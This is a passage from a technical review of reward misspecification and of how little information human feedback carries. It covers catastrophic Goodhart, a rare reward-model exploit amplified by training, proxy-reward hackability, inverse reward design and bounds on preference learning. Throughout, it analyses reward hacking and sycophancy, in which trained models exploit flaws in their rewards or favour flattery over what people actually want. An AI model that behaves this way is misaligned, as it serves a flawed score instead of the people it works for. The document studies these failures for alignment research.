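To see why this defeats the penalty, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. If training makes the model give such answers 1% of the time, the average reward rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15. With errors above a million, the model would need to give such answers only once in 100,000 times to gain the same 10 points, and the KL divergence would fall to about 0.0003. If the errors were normal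 with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 1,000 would be so rare that giving such answers 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence to about 5,000.

With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn arbitrarily high average reward while almost always behaving like the starting model. If true value has a light tail, the model's true value also stays close to the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though in their theorem the new model ends up no better than the old one, not far worse. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit.

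The heavy-tail theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which may allow true value to grow too. They worry more about developers capping KL divergence at a fixed level.

They also looked for heavy tails in two fairly small open reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while producing a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for so much divergence. This is some evidence against heavy tails in those models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and newer reward models may differ.

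Light tails are not enough for safety if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why other researchers have measured falling quality under heavy optimisation. In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but is noisy on ordinary ones. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and answers with a true value between −1 and 1 get an error with a standard deviation of 2. The scores are right on average at every level of quality. But answers that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, while those that score above 3 average 0.34, because most of them are ordinary answers with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues state that the average goes to 0 as selection becomes stricter. With their numbers it should instead rise slowly towards 1, the top of the noisy range,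 but their main point holds because the gain no longer grows without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and true value are independent. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where true value is low, so optimisation drives true value towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The weight of the tail alone therefore does not determine whether optimising a flawed reward does harm.

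Heavy-tailed error looks more like a poor choice of reward than an inability to communicate more about what people want. A developer can remove the problem by capping the reward, which requires no further information about people's preferences. The cap is a drawback where the stakes really are extreme. Kwa and colleagues point out that an agent trading stocks should care about huge gains and losses, and a capped reward would give it no reason to.

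### Why a small training error is not enough

A developer normally checks a reward model by comparing its scores with human judgements of sample answers. A reward model can pass this check and still do serious harm to the model trained on it. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reward model gives that answer +10 points when it deserves −10, and correctly gives every other answer 0. The average error is only 0.002 points. But with a KL penalty of strength β = 1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the exploit by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The exploit grows to 69% of answers, and the average true value drops from almost 0 to −6.9.

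The developer might not see any error before training. If people judge 5,000 random answers, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the exploit.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a general bound on regret for training with a KL penalty. Regret is how much the developer loses by training on a learned reward instead of the true one. The bound depends on the learned reward's error on the answers that people judged, and on a coverage factor. This factor measures how well those answers represent the models between the one the learned reward would produce and the one the true reward would produce. More labels reduce the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so the paper focuses on choosing which answers to label.

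Average error can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a reward model doubles all its scores, its average error changes, but best-of-N sampling still picks the same answer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should instead measure how often the reward model ranks pairs of answers incorrectly, and proves that best-of-N is optimal if this error rate is small. Reward hacking can still occur when N is large. To reduce it, the paper adds a penalty for answers that the starting model was unlikely to write.

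The right comparison would repair the reward, as with the business-plan comments that never opened with criticism, because a person who saw the exploit could reject it with one click. Labelling randomly chosen answers is a slow way to find the exploit, so the developer would do better to have people judge answers from the partly trained model, where the exploit is already common.

### Leaving out something people care about

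*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but can name only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The person gives a robot a proxy that increases with each named attribute. The robot increases the proxy as far as it can, and the proxy is its only connection to what the person wants. Because resources are limited, at some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

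They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so the best possible result is 5 for each, a total of 20. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more work and money, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers ask only for revenue and engagement.

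Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The system raises revenue and engagement evenly, and once it runs out of spare resources, it takes them evenly from diversity and well-being. The total first rises to 20, when the proxy is 10. The system can then increase the proxy to 14.1 by reducing diversity and well-being to zero, which leaves the total at 14.1, lower than at the start.

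The loss in this example is limited because no attribute falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases where the loss has no limit. They assume that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when further gains in an attribute matter less and less or require more and more resources. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually pushes true value below any given level, as long as an attribute left out of the proxy can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the person leaves out.

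This theorem supports both explanations. The robot does harm because its reward is wrong, and better optimisation makes the harm worse. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person can name only some attributes, so the reward would be wrong whichever attributes the person chose. Bits are a poor measure of this limit, because the proxy can be any continuous function that increases with the named attributes. It could contain an enormous amount of detail about revenue and engagement and still omit well-being.

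The paper's remedies also suggest that the difficulty lies in communication. Suppose the robot can hold every unnamed attribute constant, and the person can update the proxy regularly. The person then needs to name only two attributes at a time, the one where extra resources would do the most good and the one where they would do the least. The robot shifts resources between them, the person names the next pair, and the process converges on the best possible state. Someone who can name only two attributes at a time can therefore succeed by sending many messages, even though a single message would fail. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that holding everything else constant will be hard in practice.

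Marklund and colleagues express the designer's limit in bits. Besides showing that a proxy cannot contain more information than the designer sent, they prove how much it must contain to be safe when a very capable agent maximises it. The minimum is

(1/p) · D(v ‖ v₀)

bits. Here v is the lowest acceptable average true value, and v₀ is a value slightly above what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and v₀. The remaining quantity, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. If p is one in a million, the agent needs something like a million safe outcomes to choose from, because it will find most of them impossible.

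With v = 0.5, v₀ = 0.001 and p = one in a million, a safe proxy needs about four million bits, which is only half a megabyte of data but requires at least four million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues get much larger numbers for a coding agent. They suppose that describing one possible future of a software system might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such descriptions. This seems too pessimistic, because pointing to some safe outcome takes far fewer bits than describing one exactly, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

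They also assume that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes. They argue that this is unlikely to help much, but leave other kinds of generalisation for later work. A language model that knows a lot about people presumably generalises much more widely.

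Marklund and colleagues prove that even a short message can help in this model. Under a mild condition, an agent that only weakly optimises a suitable proxy with very few bits does better than an agent that knows nothing about the designer's preferences or its environment. They also suggest letting the designer correct the proxy while the agent works, but their theorems do not cover this.

### Why almost any proxy can go wrong

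A developer might hope for a proxy that is incomplete but safe, meaning that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this idea exactly. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Two reward functions are hackable if some policy π′ has a higher average value than another policy π under one reward and a lower average value under the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

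Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it may be indifferent when the owner is not, but it never ranks two sets of clean rooms in the opposite order.

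However, this safety disappears once the robot can choose at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, while another tosses a coin and cleans the attic if it lands heads. The owner values the first at 1 point and the second at 0.5, but the proxy gives them 0 and 0.5, which reverses the owner's ranking.

The same trick works very generally. Suppose two rewards have the same best policy, worth 1, and the same worst policy, worth 0, but a third policy is worth 0.7 under one reward and 0.4 under the other. A lottery that follows the best policy 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time is worth 0.55 under both rewards, so it is worse than the third policy under the first reward and better under the second. Such a lottery exists whenever the two rewards give a policy different values. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that cannot toss a single coin at the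 start and must randomise at each step. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value.

It does not help to consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But if the robot must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

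The definition applies however the proxy came to be incomplete, whether the designer chose badly or ran out of time to explain. It is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. If a proxy assigns the third policy 0.69 instead of 0.70, the pair is already hackable, but switching to a lottery worth 0.695 lowers the true reward by only 0.005. Training also may not find a reversal that is possible. Some reversals are harmless because they involve behaviour that earns little proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

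*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee. It uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that, under its assumptions, the corrected proxy is unhackable when comparing only its optimal policy with a given reference policy. Under those assumptions, a developer who replaces the reference policy with that optimal policy will not get one that scores higher but is really worse. Other changes that raise the proxy score may still be unsafe.

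### Treating the written reward as evidence

These results all assume that the agent takes the proxy literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should instead treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants. The paper compares this to how people understand language. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

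In their model, the designer has a particular training environment in mind and picks a reward that works well there. The chance that a designer with target preference w* writes the reward w̃ is proportional to

e^(b · V(w̃, w*))

where V is the average true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The number b is larger if the designer is better at choosing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the preferences that could have led to it.

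Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward for maps that contain only grass, dirt and targets. The robot then enters a map where 5% of the squares are lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through them. A robot using inverse reward design takes into account that the training maps had no lava, so the designer would have seen the same behaviour whatever value the reward gave to lava. The written reward therefore contains no information about lava's true value, and the robot remains uncertain about it.

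Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose crossing it could be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, all equally likely, and the shortcut saves 2 points of travel. Crossing is then worth +2 on average, so a robot that maximises the average would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst case, which is −8, so it goes round. In their experiments, combining uncertainty with worst-case planning led the robot into lava less often than taking the reward literally, even when the robot had no lava sensor. The method did less well when the designer based the reward on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the three familiar types, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

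The method treats a flawed reward as incomplete communication. If the reward has no penalty for lava, the robot assumes the designer has not yet said how to value lava, rather than that it should ignore lava. Further information from the designer is therefore useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be important, because a robot that always plans for the worst case will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards as separate evidence about one target preference. If one of those environments contains lava, the designer can specify how to value it.

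Inverse reward design works best when the designer has left something out of the reward. It assumes that designers choose rewards that are roughly right for the training environment, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave designers' systematic mistakes to later work. If a designer rewards flattery in the training environment, the method will probably infer that the designer wants flattery.

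## Theory of learning preferences through a limited channel

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as a message from the designer. Other theorems start from the feedback itself and set limits that hold for any learner, because the feedback does not contain enough information about the preferences. These theorems are the mathematical core of the narrow-channel explanation, although some prove less than they seem to.

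### A floor on the error

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes feedback as a chain. A person starts with a target preference U, forms a judgement H about the case at hand, and expresses that judgement as feedback Y. The learner receives only the feedback and the public context, such as the user's request.

Information can get lost at both steps. Someone comparing two long business plans may care about twenty things but have time to judge only three of them, and a click then squeezes those three judgements into one. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, states that no later step can recover what an earlier step lost:

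I(U; Y) ≤ min{ I(U; H), I(H; Y) }

If a judgement contains 3 bits about the target, even a long written explanation of it conveys at most those 3 bits, and a single click conveys at most one. Cao expects the judgement to be a tighter limit than how it is expressed in most cases, citing research in economics and psychology on how people simplify decisions. If that is right, Musk's brain implants would mostly help people convey the same information faster.

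The next step is to relate missing bits to mistakes. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely target preferences, each of which calls for a different answer. The learner's loss is 0 for the right answer and 1 for any other. Identifying the target takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and the channel delivers 3, so the learner still lacks 7 bits on average.

Now imagine that someone who knows the target corrects the learner's guess. They need at most one bit to tell the learner whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, they need at most 10 more bits to name the right target. If the learner is wrong with probability P, the correction therefore takes at most 1 + 10P bits on average. It has to supply the missing 7 bits, so 7 ≤ 1 + 10P, and P is at least 0.6. With M targets and a channel capacity of C bits, the same argument gives

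P ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

This is a form of Fano's inequality. Cao rearranges it to find the minimum capacity needed for a given error rate. Keeping the error rate to 10% requires at least 8 bits with 1,024 targets, and at least 17 bits with about a million. Cao concludes that a model meant to serve many value systems needs a correspondingly better channel.

The floor on the learner's error rate can be almost exact. Suppose there are 1,024 possible targets, and the feedback names the right one 40% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. This feedback carries about 3 bits, and a learner who always accepts it will be wrong 60% of the time. But a different 3-bit channel might divide the targets into eight equal groups and reliably report the right group. That leaves 128 candidates, so the learner will be wrong 99.2% of the time. Two channels with the same capacity can therefore differ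 greatly in how useful they are.

The floor also depends on how much loss a near miss causes. Suppose the target is a ranking of seven items, and the loss is the share of the 21 pairs that the learner orders wrongly. There are 5,040 possible rankings, more than 1,024, but two of them may differ in only one pair. Cao's general formula multiplies the floor by the smallest loss a wrong guess can cause, here 1/21. With a 3-bit channel, the guaranteed loss is only about 0.03.

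### Whether more labels can cross the floor

Cao claims that adding labels cannot bring the error below the floor. The formula does omit the number of labels, but this is because the learner in the theorem sees one piece of feedback and then acts, so the capacity is a limit per judgement. In the part of the paper about training data, where every label comes with its own freshly drawn target, Cao proves that m labels can carry up to m times the capacity of one, plus whatever the context reveals.

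In ordinary preference training, thousands of labels concern the same target or overlapping ones. If a person gives m independent judgements about one of the 1,024 targets, the channel can deliver up to 3m bits. The floor then becomes 1 − (3m + 1)/10, which is 0.6 after one judgement, 0.3 after two and zero after three.

The real error also falls, though more slowly. The channel that names the right target 40% of the time can give any of 1,023 wrong names, so the same wrong name rarely comes up twice. After ten independent reports, a learner who picks the most frequent name is right about 95% of the time. More labels have cut the error from 60% to about 5% without widening the channel.

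This works only if the errors are independent. Suppose a person forms one mistaken impression and bases every label on it. More labels then provide more information about the impression, but by the data-processing inequality they cannot provide more information about the target than the impression contains. In that case Cao's claim is right, and the floor holds for any number of labels. The robotic hand that people judged from flat images is an example. But Cao excludes this case by assuming that people's judgements are independent from one sample to the next.

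Cao also derives an upper limit on the error, using a standard theory of how learned rules perform on new data. The paper's main result is that the same capacity controls both limits. For the 3-bit channel, however, the upper limit is too high to rule out any possible loss, because the capacity alone adds 1.02 to it and the loss can never exceed 1.

Cao uses the two limits to explain sycophancy. Once a learner has extracted everything the feedback contains about the target, further training can only fit regularities of the channel, such as raters' fondness for praise. This is plausible, and it resembles what happened to the learner that became increasingly sure that people want long comments. But Cao reports no experiment and leaves measuring the capacity of human feedback to future work.

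### How much two parties must communicate to agree

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) allows messages in both directions. A group of N agents, some human and some artificial, starts with different expectations about M tasks. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for every task differ by at most a small ε.

Nayebi builds on work by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson proved that if two parties start from the same prior, meaning the same beliefs before either learns anything privately, the number of messages they need to agree does not depend on how many states the world can be in. Nayebi lets the priors differ, which is more realistic for a person and a machine. The number of messages that guarantees agreement then grows in proportion to D, the number of states a task can be in.

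The upper bound on the number of messages needed grows in proportion to D, which grows exponentially with the number of details that matter. A task with 20 yes-or-no details has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. The parties may need far fewer messages than this bound.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound. For the hardest tasks, the agents must exchange on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

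bits. For one person and one AI system with 1,000 tasks and a tolerance of 1%, this comes to about 27,000 bits if the unknown constant is 1. That is less than four kilobytes. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the cost, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, so nothing here is exponential. The cost becomes prohibitive only when the number of tasks or agents is itself astronomical, for instance if every request that anyone could make counts as a separate task. The tasks would also have to be unrelated, because what a person wants from one business letter says a lot about what they want from the next.

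Under different assumptions, where the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, Nayebi's analysis finds that the time they need grows exponentially with D. With a million states, no computer could finish. But this result is for agents that reason about every state separately and have no shared starting point, unlike people who work together.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), the published version, presents tasks, agents and states as three basic barriers. In the abstract, Nayebi writes that once there are enough tasks or agents, no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid the alignment overhead. Nayebi also calls reward hacking "globally inevitable" when there are many states and few samples, because the samples miss rare states with high losses. The exploit that appeared in one answer out of 10,000 is an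 example of this problem. With a million states, labeling 10,000 different states covers 1% of them.

"Inevitable" is too strong as a description of actual training. A gap in coverage does harm only if the learner misjudges the missing states and training then pushes the model towards them. A learner that generalises well will judge many of those states correctly. Nayebi's practical advice, which does not depend on inevitability, is to concentrate human oversight on the cases where mistakes are most dangerous instead of spreading it evenly.

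Agreement is also not quite the same as alignment. Both parties in this framework change their minds, so a business owner who wanted criticism first could reach agreement with the assistant by adopting the assistant's view. And even if the assistant correctly estimates what the owner wants, the theorems do not cover whether it acts on that estimate.

### An estimate of the number of comparisons

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, studies two agents with different amounts of memory. The one with less memory lumps together situations that the other can tell apart. If agent A distinguishes five kinds of situation and agent B only two, A has to send B extra information before B can respond as A intends. When all five kinds are equally common and B's two groups differ little in size, this takes about log₂ 5 − log₂ 2 = 1.3 bits at every step. If A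 sends much less than that, some of its intentions get lost whatever code the agents use.

Nixon then applies the idea to RLHF and offers a formula for the number of comparisons:

N ≥ ½ (log₂ |Q_A| − log₂ |Q_H|) + a term that grows with log(1/ε)

Here |Q_A| is the number of kinds of situation the AI can distinguish, |Q_H| is the number the person can distinguish, and ε is the error the developer will tolerate. The factor of one half assumes that a comparison carries up to 2 bits, which is possible only if people also rate how strongly they prefer an answer.

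If the AI distinguishes a million kinds of situation and the person a thousand, the first term comes to five comparisons, whereas developers collect many thousands. Either the true numbers of kinds are vastly larger, or the formula leaves out most of what makes preferences hard to learn. Nobody knows how to count these kinds for a language model, and Nixon calls the formula "a structural prediction about functional dependence, not a computable numerical bound".

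The application has two other problems. In the theorem, the AI sends messages to the human, whereas preference comparisons go from the human to the AI. The theorem also gives a number of bits per step, but the formula converts this into a total number of comparisons without specifying the number of steps. The formula is best read as speculation about how the number of comparisons might grow.

Nixon's simulations are more informative because they show how much the receiver's own knowledge matters. In a small artificial environment, the sender distinguished 781 kinds of history and the receiver 289. Based on these counts alone, the sender would need 1.43 bits per step. But fewer bits are needed because some kinds of history are much more common than others and the receiver can see part of what is going on. Nixon calculated that 0.29 bits per step would be enough in theory when the agents behaved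 at random, and 0.08 when they behaved sensibly, which made events more predictable. A sender who ignored what the receiver already knew would have needed 2.39 bits per step, about 30 times as much.

These are ideal rates for very long messages. In another test in the same environment, where Nixon demanded greater accuracy for longer tasks, the working codes needed between 5 and 12 bits per step, while the lower bound from counting was between 0.43 and 2.29. A lower bound can therefore be far below what a real method needs.

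### What unlimited feedback leaves open

All of these results assume a limited amount of feedback. Research on identifiability examines what would remain unknown even with unlimited feedback. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) shows which reward functions would produce exactly the same data under each of several kinds of feedback.

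In the standard model of comparisons, only differences between scores matter. If the developer adds 5 points to every answer's score, the predictions stay the same, so comparisons cannot reveal the overall level. If people only compare answers to the same request, the amount added could also differ between requests without changing the predictions. This does no harm when the model is choosing between answers to one request, but it could if the developer used the score to decide which requests the model answers well enough to work without supervision.

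Perfectly consistent comparisons would reveal even less, since they show only the order of the answers. How often people switch between two answers indicates how far apart the scores are.

Demonstrations can show which option a person likes best without showing how she ranks the others. If a commuter takes the train every day, although she could also take the bus or drive, a learner who watches her for ten years will know that she likes the train best, but not whether she prefers the bus to the car. This doesn't matter while the trains are running, but during a strike the learner has to guess. If she occasionally took the bus by mistake and almost never the car, those mistakes would help the learner infer her second choice, provided it knew how her mistakes depend on her preferences.

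It can also be unclear which part of a route earns the reward. Suppose every route to a customer passes through the same checkpoint. One reward function gives a delivery robot 10 points for reaching the customer, and another gives it 4 points at the checkpoint and 6 at the customer's door. Both functions give every completed route 10 points, so comparing completed routes can't show whether the owner values the checkpoint for its own sake.

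Under the paper's test, an ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same decision in the intended use. A reward learned from the commuter is good enough for planning her ordinary journeys but not for planning around a strike. As with the comments that never opened with criticism, asking a different question would help, but more feedback of the same kind would not.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

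Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, found a deeper ambiguity. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's habits, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both the reward and the planner from them.

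A user who always clicks on the more flattering of two answers may want flattery and choose accordingly. They may instead want honest criticism but be unable to resist praise. They may even dislike flattery and systematically pick the opposite of what they want. Each of these pairs of reward and planner predicts the same clicks, so more clicks would not show which is right. Observing the rest of the user's life would not either, because different pairs can explain all behaviour in the same way, including what the user says about their own preferences.

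Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behavior does not work in general. Putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner turns a description of a person who wants some outcome and pursues it into a description of a person who wants the reverse and consistently fails to get it. The second description is only a few symbols longer than the first.

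Another candidate explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. This is likely to be simpler than the true explanation, which must list the ways people go wrong. A learner biased toward simple explanations may therefore infer that people never make mistakes.

The missing information can be as little as one bit, enough to tell a preference from its opposite, as with the green and red buttons. Behaviour cannot provide this bit, so someone has to build an assumption about human mistakes into the learner. If that assumption is false, the learner will reach wrong conclusions however many comparisons it gets, as with the raters who favoured long comments. The problem is therefore partly one of reward misspecification.

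The theorem is less discouraging in practice than it sounds. People infer one another's preferences every day because they share assumptions, for example that a man who shouts at his children and apologises an hour later probably did not want to shout. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner assumes only that shorter descriptions are more likely to be correct. A language model is trained on many accounts of regret, temptation and error that people wrote using those shared assumptions. Learning preferences from these accounts still requires assuming that they are evidence about what people want, but that assumption is reasonable.

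### Whether values are learnable only if they have few dimensions

The LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values are learnable only because evolution forced human motivation through a small number of simple channels in the brain. On this view, the bottleneck helps with alignment, though it makes human values inconsistent as a side effect. If thousands of independent quantities drove people's behaviour, the post argues, no feasible number of observations would be enough to learn what people value.

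The post's figures come from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their set-up, the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of a situation, such as speed or distance from other cars. A learner watches an expert, estimates the average amount of each feature that the expert obtains, and looks for a way of acting that obtains about the same amounts. If all the averages match, the learner does about as well as the expert, whatever the weights are. A sufficient number of demonstrations is

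m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

where ε is the tolerated loss and δ is the chance of failure. The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count, so that γ = 0.9 corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead and γ = 0.99 to about a hundred.

The factor k comes from the way errors combine. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the k features, so if those errors are equal, the total is √k times as large as each one. To keep the total fixed, the learner must estimate each feature √k times more accurately. That takes k times as many demonstrations, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The logarithm accounts for the chance that any one of the k estimates is far off.

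With the post's values of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps ahead (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Having 1,000 features instead of 10 multiplies the number of samples needed by about 177, which the post rounds to 200. The post calls needing at least 20 billion samples hopeless.

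The calculation is correct, but it does not support the conclusion. Abbeel and Ng's theorem states how many demonstrations suffice, and the post treats this as the number a learner needs. A different calculation shows how much room there is between the two. Suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward within a fixed range. The error in the total reward can then be no larger than the largest error in any single feature. The learner no longer needs the extra accuracy, and the factor k disappears:

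m = 2 / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

With a horizon of about 100 steps, this formula gives 12 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 million for 1,000, a difference of less than a factor of two. These numbers are still large because the horizon is long, and they too are sufficient but may not be necessary. Abbeel and Ng's method also aims to match the expert's performance, so neither formula measures how hard it is to find out what the expert values.

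The post also cites evidence from inside language models. *Alignment is Localized* reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training using only four components of the change inside a model. One commenter adds that when narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, researchers often find that one or a few directions control the behaviour. A direction is a pattern across the model's internal numbers that researchers can turn up or down.

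Another commenter objects that such a direction depends on everything else the model knows. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but sending an alien a single number wouldn't explain elephants, because the alien would first need the concept that the number refers to. The first commenter largely accepts this and suggests that a decent approximation of goodness must at least fit inside a model of about 8 gigabytes. Describing goodness could therefore take up to about 64 billion bits, even if one number is enough to adjust it within a model.

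The same critic questions the role of evolution, arguing that simple reward circuits in the brain can produce complicated values because a person's values also depend on a lifetime of experience. This is close to Wentworth's view that a compact generator works on large amounts of data, so a small number of brain channels would not by itself make the resulting values simple.

The post proposes a test but reports no data. If human values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over roughly the first 150 comparisons and slowly after that. The test would need a learner with little prior knowledge of people, because a pretrained model could predict most choices after a few comparisons even if human values had thousands of dimensions.

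### What prior knowledge changes

That difficulty affects most of the theorems above. Cao's error floor assumes that all targets are equally likely, Nayebi's agents have no common prior, and Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has no information about how people err. A pretrained language model starts with better information in all three respects, which changes the calculations considerably.

In the earlier example with 1,024 targets and a 3-bit channel, pretraining might lead the learner to put 90% probability on eight targets, divided equally among them, and to spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining 1,016. The learner would then need about 4.2 bits on average to identify the target instead of 10, and Fano's lower bound on the probability of error would drop from 0.6 to about 0.02.

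One reliable 3-bit answer can separate the eight likely targets, so a learner with prior knowledge picks the right target 90% of the time. Without that knowledge, a learner given a 3-bit answer would be right at most eight times out of 1,024, or 0.8%.

Prior knowledge does not refute the lower bounds, because the learner received the missing bits earlier, during pretraining. But those bits cost developers much less than feedback does. The pretraining text already exists, it runs to trillions of words, and nobody wrote it to give feedback to a model. Developers pay people to judge particular answers, and those judgements supply the bits that are scarce according to the narrow-channel explanation.

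However, prior knowledge increases the amount of feedback needed from users with unusual preferences. In the example, each of the 1,016 unlikely targets has a probability of about one in 10,000, so identifying one of them takes about 13.3 bits, compared with 10 for a learner that initially treats all targets as equally likely. These users have to give more feedback because it must outweigh the initial assumption that they want what most people want.

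## Measurements of how much information training signals carry

Cao's error floor depends on the capacity of human feedback. Cao did not measure that capacity, but published figures on how often raters agree allow a rough estimate. Engineers have also counted the bits of information in another kind of training, where a model learns to solve maths problems, and have tested how little of the model has to change for it to improve.

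### Preference labels

A comparison without noise carries at most one bit. Suppose instead that a label is right 73% of the time, that errors are equally likely in both directions, and that either answer was equally likely to be the better one. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the label is

−0.73 · log₂ 0.73 − 0.27 · log₂ 0.27 ≈ 0.84 bits

so the label carries about 0.16 bits. At that rate, 50,000 independent labels carry at most about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, which is the size of a paragraph or two of plain text.

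The 73% figure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with labels from about 40 contractors. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

However, the rate at which raters agree can differ from the rate at which they are right. If two raters are each right with probability q and make independent errors, they are both right or both wrong with probability q² + (1 − q)². For an agreement rate of 72.6%, q is about 84%, and each label carries 0.36 bits, more than twice the first estimate. But raters who share a bias, such as a taste for longer answers, can agree far more often than they are right. InstructGPT's labellers also had to guess what users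 wanted from their written requests, so even an accurate record of the labellers' judgements could misrepresent the users' judgements.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) allows a partial check on whether labellers' errors are independent. On summary pairs that several people had judged, single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed 77% of the time. If the labellers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, the majority would have agreed 81% of the time. Some of the disagreement therefore does not average out, perhaps because labellers make the same mistakes or because the researchers' own choices were noisy.

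The researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the pairs, agreement rose to about 95%. By the same formula, one researcher's choice carries 0.28 bits of information about another's at 80% agreement and 0.71 bits at 95%. But researchers can come to agree because someone notices an oversight or because one person persuades the other, and only the first makes the labels more accurate.

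Counting comparisons can also overstate how much information a dataset contains. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but there are only 362,880 possible rankings, so it carries at most 18.5 bits. When the researchers treated the comparisons as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because comparisons from the same ranking overlapped so much. If all 33,000 requests in the dataset had come with nine answers, it would have contained about 1.2 million comparisons but at most 610,000 bits, even if the rankings had no noise.

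### A written statement of principles

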